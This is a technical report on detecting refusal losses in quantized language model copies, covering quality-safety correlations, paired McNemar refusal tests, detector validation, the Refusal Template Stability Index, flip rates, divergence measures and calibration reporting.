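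Kadadekar examined this question for text-quality metrics, using GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ copies. Kadadekar paired each of three quality metrics with each of six safety metrics, once as raw scores and once as changes from the baseline, and calculated a correlation for each pairing across the copies of each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

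The table gives two of these pairings, both from Banterhearts. Coherence is a score based on sentence embeddings, which represent each sentence's meaning as numbers. The figures cover 41 copies because the project added the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the two largest models later.

| Model | Copies | BERTScore and refusal | Coherence and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −0.28 | −0.57 |
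| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 | −0.46 | −0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +0.57 | +0.35 |
| Phi-2 | 7 | −0.69 | +0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | +0.94 | +0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | −0.61 | −0.58 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality and refusals fell together, so a drop in quality would have been a good warning. In Llama-3.2-3B, the least coherent copies refused more than the original. The coherence correlations are statistically significant in both models, which is good evidence that the models differ.

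The count of 36 out of 36 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated, each model's correlation would be positive or negative at random. All six would have the same sign only 2 times in 64, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would change sign between models by chance. Even if the true correlation were 0.5 in every model, about half of the pairings would change sign with only eight copies of each model. The result is evidence against a strong link that is the same in every model, but it does not show that most models have real links in opposite directions. Kadadekar likewise treats the sign changes as a rough screen and relies more on the hidden-danger rows.

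Pooling the models can also mislead in practice. Across all 41 copies, the correlation between BERTScore and refusal is 0.12. Without Llama-3.2-1B, it rises to 0.49 and becomes statistically significant (p = 0.004). A team that had tested only the other five models could have adopted BERTScore as a warning and then applied it to Llama-3.2-1B, whose AWQ and GPTQ copies gained more than 8 points of BERTScore while losing over 60 points of refusal.

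One quality metric, ROUGE-L, is fairly consistently linked with safety. It measures how much of a reference answer's wording a text reproduces. After allowing for differences between models, higher ROUGE-L scores went with lower refusal rates as measured by the judge (correlation −0.63, interval −0.79 to −0.38). Banterhearts advises teams to treat an unexpected improvement in quality as a warning sign.

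Banterhearts attributes the copies' higher quality scores to their complying with harmful requests instead of giving short refusals. That cannot be right as stated, because the quality scores come from separate prompts, such as requests for summaries and ordinary questions. A few extreme copies may account for much of the correlation. ROUGE-L rose by 26 and 27 points in the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-1B, and the project suggests that these copies wrote longer, more structured text that happens to score well on such metrics.

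### How large a decisive test would have to be

A study would need about 29 copies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between changes in ECE and changes in refusal, and about 85 copies to detect one of 0.3. These figures assume independent copies, so a study with several copies of each model would need more.

Kadadekar's full set of 45 quantized copies would be a good place to start a direct test, since it includes stable copies as well as unsafe ones. Each copy has already answered 485 questions from MMLU and ARC. If the researchers recorded the option probabilities, or reran the questions to get them, they could calculate an actual ECE for every copy. With 485 questions and ten bins, the noise floor would be about 0.05, which is larger than most of the changes in ECE that quantization causes. This noise would make a real link between ECE and safety loss look weaker,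 so the study would probably need several thousand questions per copy.

To check whether the warning works on new models, the researchers could choose a threshold using five of the models, apply it to every copy of the sixth, and repeat this for each model in turn. Leaving out one copy at a time would be too easy a test, because other copies of the same model would still help set the threshold.

A warning based on calibration error should also do better than one based only on which quantizer was used. In this set, flagging every AWQ and GPTQ copy would catch seven of the nine hidden-danger rows while sending only 11 of the 45 copies for safety tests. The other four flagged copies had also lost refusals.

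## Checks that detect safety losses more directly

A team that wants to know whether a quantized copy refuses fewer harmful requests than the original can send the same requests to both and compare the replies. This takes less computing time than the search for substitutes might suggest. Kadadekar needed about 35 hours on one graphics processor to run the safety evaluation for all 51 rows, and about 15 more for the model judge to label the replies. The total was roughly one hour per copy, including 485 quiz questions unrelated to safety. The quality evaluation took about 40 hours. Larger models would take longer, since none of these had more than about 7 billion weights.

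### Comparing refusals prompt by prompt

Suppose a team sends 520 harmful requests, the number in AdvBench, to both models.

| | Copy refuses | Copy complies |
|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 273 | 39 |
| Original complies | 13 | 195 |

The refusal rate falls from 60% to 55%, a net loss of 26 refusals or 5 points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 52 prompts whose outcome changed. If quantization had no overall effect on refusals, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about √52. The test statistic is therefore

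z = (39 − 13) / √(39 + 13) = 3.6

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 4 times in 10,000. The 95% interval for the loss is 2.3 to 7.7 points. A team that treated the two rates as coming from separate sets of prompts would get z = 1.6 and could dismiss a real loss as noise.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends an exact, one-sided version of this test for detecting lost accuracy in quantized models. The paper's formula for the test's power also works for refusals. If 10% of outcomes change, about 250 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss, but a 2-point loss requires about 1,550. A team that tests many copies also needs to allow for false alarms. Abbas and colleagues use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

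Kübler and colleagues also advise dropping items that are unlikely to change, because they add work without helping to detect a difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused almost every AdvBench request both before and after quantization, so those requests are of little use for judging how well the quantized copy resists harder ones. Razan and Shivam (2026), as summarised by Kaya, found that a model's weakest refusals at full precision were the ones that failed at 4 bits. Jailbreaks and borderline requests should therefore be more sensitive to safety losses, but a test made up only of these would not measure the refusal rate that ordinary users would see.

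Some outcomes change even without quantization. When Abbas and colleagues reordered the batches, the keyword detector's label for Gemma-3-1B changed on 7 of 520 requests at 16 bits and on 50 under LLM.int8(). These random changes tend to cancel in the net loss, but they widen the interval around it. Running the original model twice with different batches gives a baseline for how often they occur.

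The team should run the same test on harmless requests, such as the 250 safe prompts in XSTest. If the quantized copy refuses fewer harmful and fewer harmless requests, it has become more likely to answer requests of either kind. If it refuses fewer harmful requests but just as many harmless ones, it has become worse at telling the two apart.

### Checking the detector at both precisions

The counts in the table come from a detector, which can miss refusals if quantization changes how the model words them. Suppose a person reads the 39 replies that the detector counted as new compliance and finds that 12 are refusals in unfamiliar wording. The corrected counts would be 27 refusals lost and 13 gained, which would reduce the net loss to 2.7 points and z to 2.2.

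Measuring the detector's accuracy on the original model's replies would not reveal this problem. Abbas and colleagues suggest labelling the responses at both precisions for each prompt whose outcome changes. In the example, that means reading 104 replies. Labelling a random sample of the other prompts' replies is also useful, because a detector can mark both replies as refusals when only the original model refused. Labellers should not know which model wrote each reply.

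The results also depend on which detector is used. On the human-labelled AdvBench replies from Abbas and colleagues, WildGuard caught 82% of the harmful or partly harmful replies, while the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 caught 57%. WildGuard also caught 95% of refusals, and 83% of the replies it marked as refusals were correctly marked. The sample contained many difficult cases, so these figures may not hold for ordinary replies.

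### The Refusal Template Stability Index

Kadadekar proposes a screen that looks at how a model refuses instead of how often. Chat models tend to open their refusals with a few stock phrases, and the copies that lost the most refusals also tended to vary these openings more. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) measures changes in four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
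- the number of different openings, divided by the number of refusals
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread more evenly over many phrases
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

This is the refusal-wording index that the failed first-token confidence probe used as its yardstick. Its formula is

RTSI = Σ wᵢ × φᵢ

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled so that the smallest change among the 45 copies counts as 0 and the largest as 1. The weight wᵢ is proportional to the strength of the feature's correlation with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and a score of 0.40 or more means high risk.

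The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening fell by 34 percentage points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

With the cutoff at 0.10, the index sent all nine hidden-danger rows and the one near case for safety testing and left 23 of the 45 copies as low risk. Kadadekar compared it with single features, with the cutoffs set to leave about the same number of copies as low risk:

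| Screen | Dangerous copies caught | Copies left as low risk |
|---|---|---|
| RTSI | 10 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Number of different openings | 9 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Change in refusal rate | 8 of 10 | 22 of 45 |
| Share of the most common opening | 7 of 10 | 23 of 45 |
| Entropy of openings | 6 of 10 | 23 of 45 |

The advantage over the best single feature is one copy, Mistral-7B at Q2_K. The two misses by the screen based on change in refusal rate are odd, since a loss of refusals is what makes a copy dangerous. Kadadekar doesn't explain them, but the screen may have used a different count of refusals.

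Kadadekar set the weights and cutoffs on the same 45 copies scored in the table. Refitting the weights with each copy left out in turn gave the same result. However, the features and cutoffs stayed fixed, and other copies of the same model remained in the data. Even if the ten dangerous copies were a fair sample, the true catch rate could be as low as 72%.

A much simpler rule, flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K copy, does almost as well on these copies. It catches all ten dangerous ones and leaves 22 of 45 as low risk, without running any model. This rule also benefits from hindsight, but the index has not yet been shown to be more useful than the name of the format.

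RTSI also saves little work. A team must generate both models' replies to harmful requests and identify the refusals, which gives it nearly everything it needs to compare refusal rates directly. The index can also fail when a model stops refusing. Kadadekar tried it on published jailbreak replies from two unrelated models, one of which had complied with all 100 requests. With no refusals, the index was zero, which would normally mean low risk. Kadadekar treats that case as insufficient data, and any team using the index would need to do the same.

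### Measuring departure from the original

Other measures compare the outputs of the original and quantized models but don't measure whether either output is safe. This makes sense when a team has already tested the original model thoroughly, because the more closely the quantized model matches it, the more of those test results should carry over.

The simplest check is the flip rate, which *Accuracy is Not All You Need* defines as the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after quantization. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the flip rates by 20% to 40%.

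Flips can also reveal changes that ECE misses. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares 16-bit and Q8_0 versions of three small decision models on 307,900 decisions. ECE moved by at most 0.04 percentage points, but between 948 and 1,240 decisions changed from right to wrong, and a number in the same range changed from wrong to right. Such changes may have causes other than rounding. In a smaller test of the largest model, switching software at 16 bits changed as many decisions as switching from 16 bits to Q8_0.

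Divergence measures use the full probabilities. If p is the original's probability for each possible token v and q is the copy's, then at one position in a text

total variation = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Both are zero when the models agree exactly, and researchers average them over many positions. Take the earlier example of an original that gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49:

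| Copy's probabilities | Flip? | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | No | 0.44 | 0.80 |

A flip and a large divergence don't always occur on the same item, but over many positions they tend to rise together. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between flips and KL divergence on MMLU. The flip rate stays close to the average total variation, but Felicio found that it grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. A copy with a quarter of another's KL divergence therefore changes about half as many tokens.

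KL figures from different reports are also hard to compare. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had changed more tokens in 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for total variation. KL divergence also needs careful programming. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that rounding errors make a standard function for computing it least reliable for the copies closest to the original.

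None of these measures shows whether a change is harmful. Felicio describes two versions of Gemma-3-4B with some weights removed. They had the same KL divergence on a set of maths problems and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33 points of accuracy and the other gained 5. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models kept their original accuracy as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01. That threshold applies to accuracy on tasks such as maths and coding, not to refusals.

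*Accuracy is Not All You Need* and Felicio's main experiments did not compare flips or divergence with lost refusals either. According to Abbas and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2026) predict flip rates from the original model's margins, but those rates still have to be linked to refusals. Razan and Shivam come closest. They used the margin at the first token and random noise in the weights to predict how many refusals would flip, but the prediction was too low.

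The figures from Abbas and colleagues allow a rough test of whether quiz flips track refusal losses. Across their eight models under NF4, the share of HaluEval outcomes that changed correlates with the loss of refusals at 0.47 (95% interval about −0.35 to 0.88). SmolLM2-1.7B had the most HaluEval flips (14.0%) and the largest refusal loss, which ECE had not detected. But Qwen2.5-0.5B had almost as many flips (13.8%) and refused slightly more than before. Without SmolLM2-1.7B, the correlation is −0.08. The correlation for TruthfulQA flips is 0.07 across all eight models.

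Divergence might be more informative if researchers measured it on the original model's own replies to harmful requests. When both models sample their replies, their refusal rates can't differ by more than the average total variation summed over the tokens that determine whether a reply is a refusal. If the first ten tokens determine this, and total variation averages 0.002 at each, the rates can differ by at most 2 points. At 0.1 per token, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A very small divergence therefore shows that refusals can't have fallen much, but a large one doesn't show that they have fallen.

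The checks differ in what a team has to prepare as well as in what they observe:

| Check | Inputs | Labels needed | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Quiz questions | Correct answers | Confidence against accuracy |
| Flip rate | Quiz questions | Correct answers | Answers that became right or wrong |
| Total variation, KL divergence | Any text | None | Changes in token probabilities |
| RTSI | Harmful requests | Which replies are refusals | Wording and length of refusals |
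| Paired refusal test | Harmful and harmless requests | Which replies are refusals, with a human check | Gained and lost refusals |

### Reporting ECE for a quantized model

ECE is still worth reporting when a product uses the model's confidence. A useful report would include:

- **The exact copy.** The quantizer, its settings and its quantization data.
- **The test.** The same questions, prompts and option order for both models, with the number of questions.
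- **The calculation.** How the confidence was obtained, and the number and type of bins, with the same edges for both models.
- **The change in ECE.** Both values and a paired interval for the difference.
- **The signed gap.** Average confidence minus accuracy for each model, with accuracy shown separately.
- **Discrimination.** AUROC for each model, and preferably the Brier score.
- **Label shift.** How often each model picks each label or option position, and the change in ECE after correcting for any shift.

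The last item matters because a label shift can look like a loss of calibration. Abbas and colleagues found this with Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ, where the model's share of "yes" answers fell from 48% to 38% under NF4 quantization.

A team can use these figures to decide whether to adjust the copy's confidences with a new temperature, add a constant to one label's score, or try another quantizer. They can also use them to check whether a percentage shown to users is still accurate and whether a cutoff for sending doubtful answers to a person needs refitting. To decide whether to release the copy to people who may send it harmful requests, the team also needs the paired refusal test.
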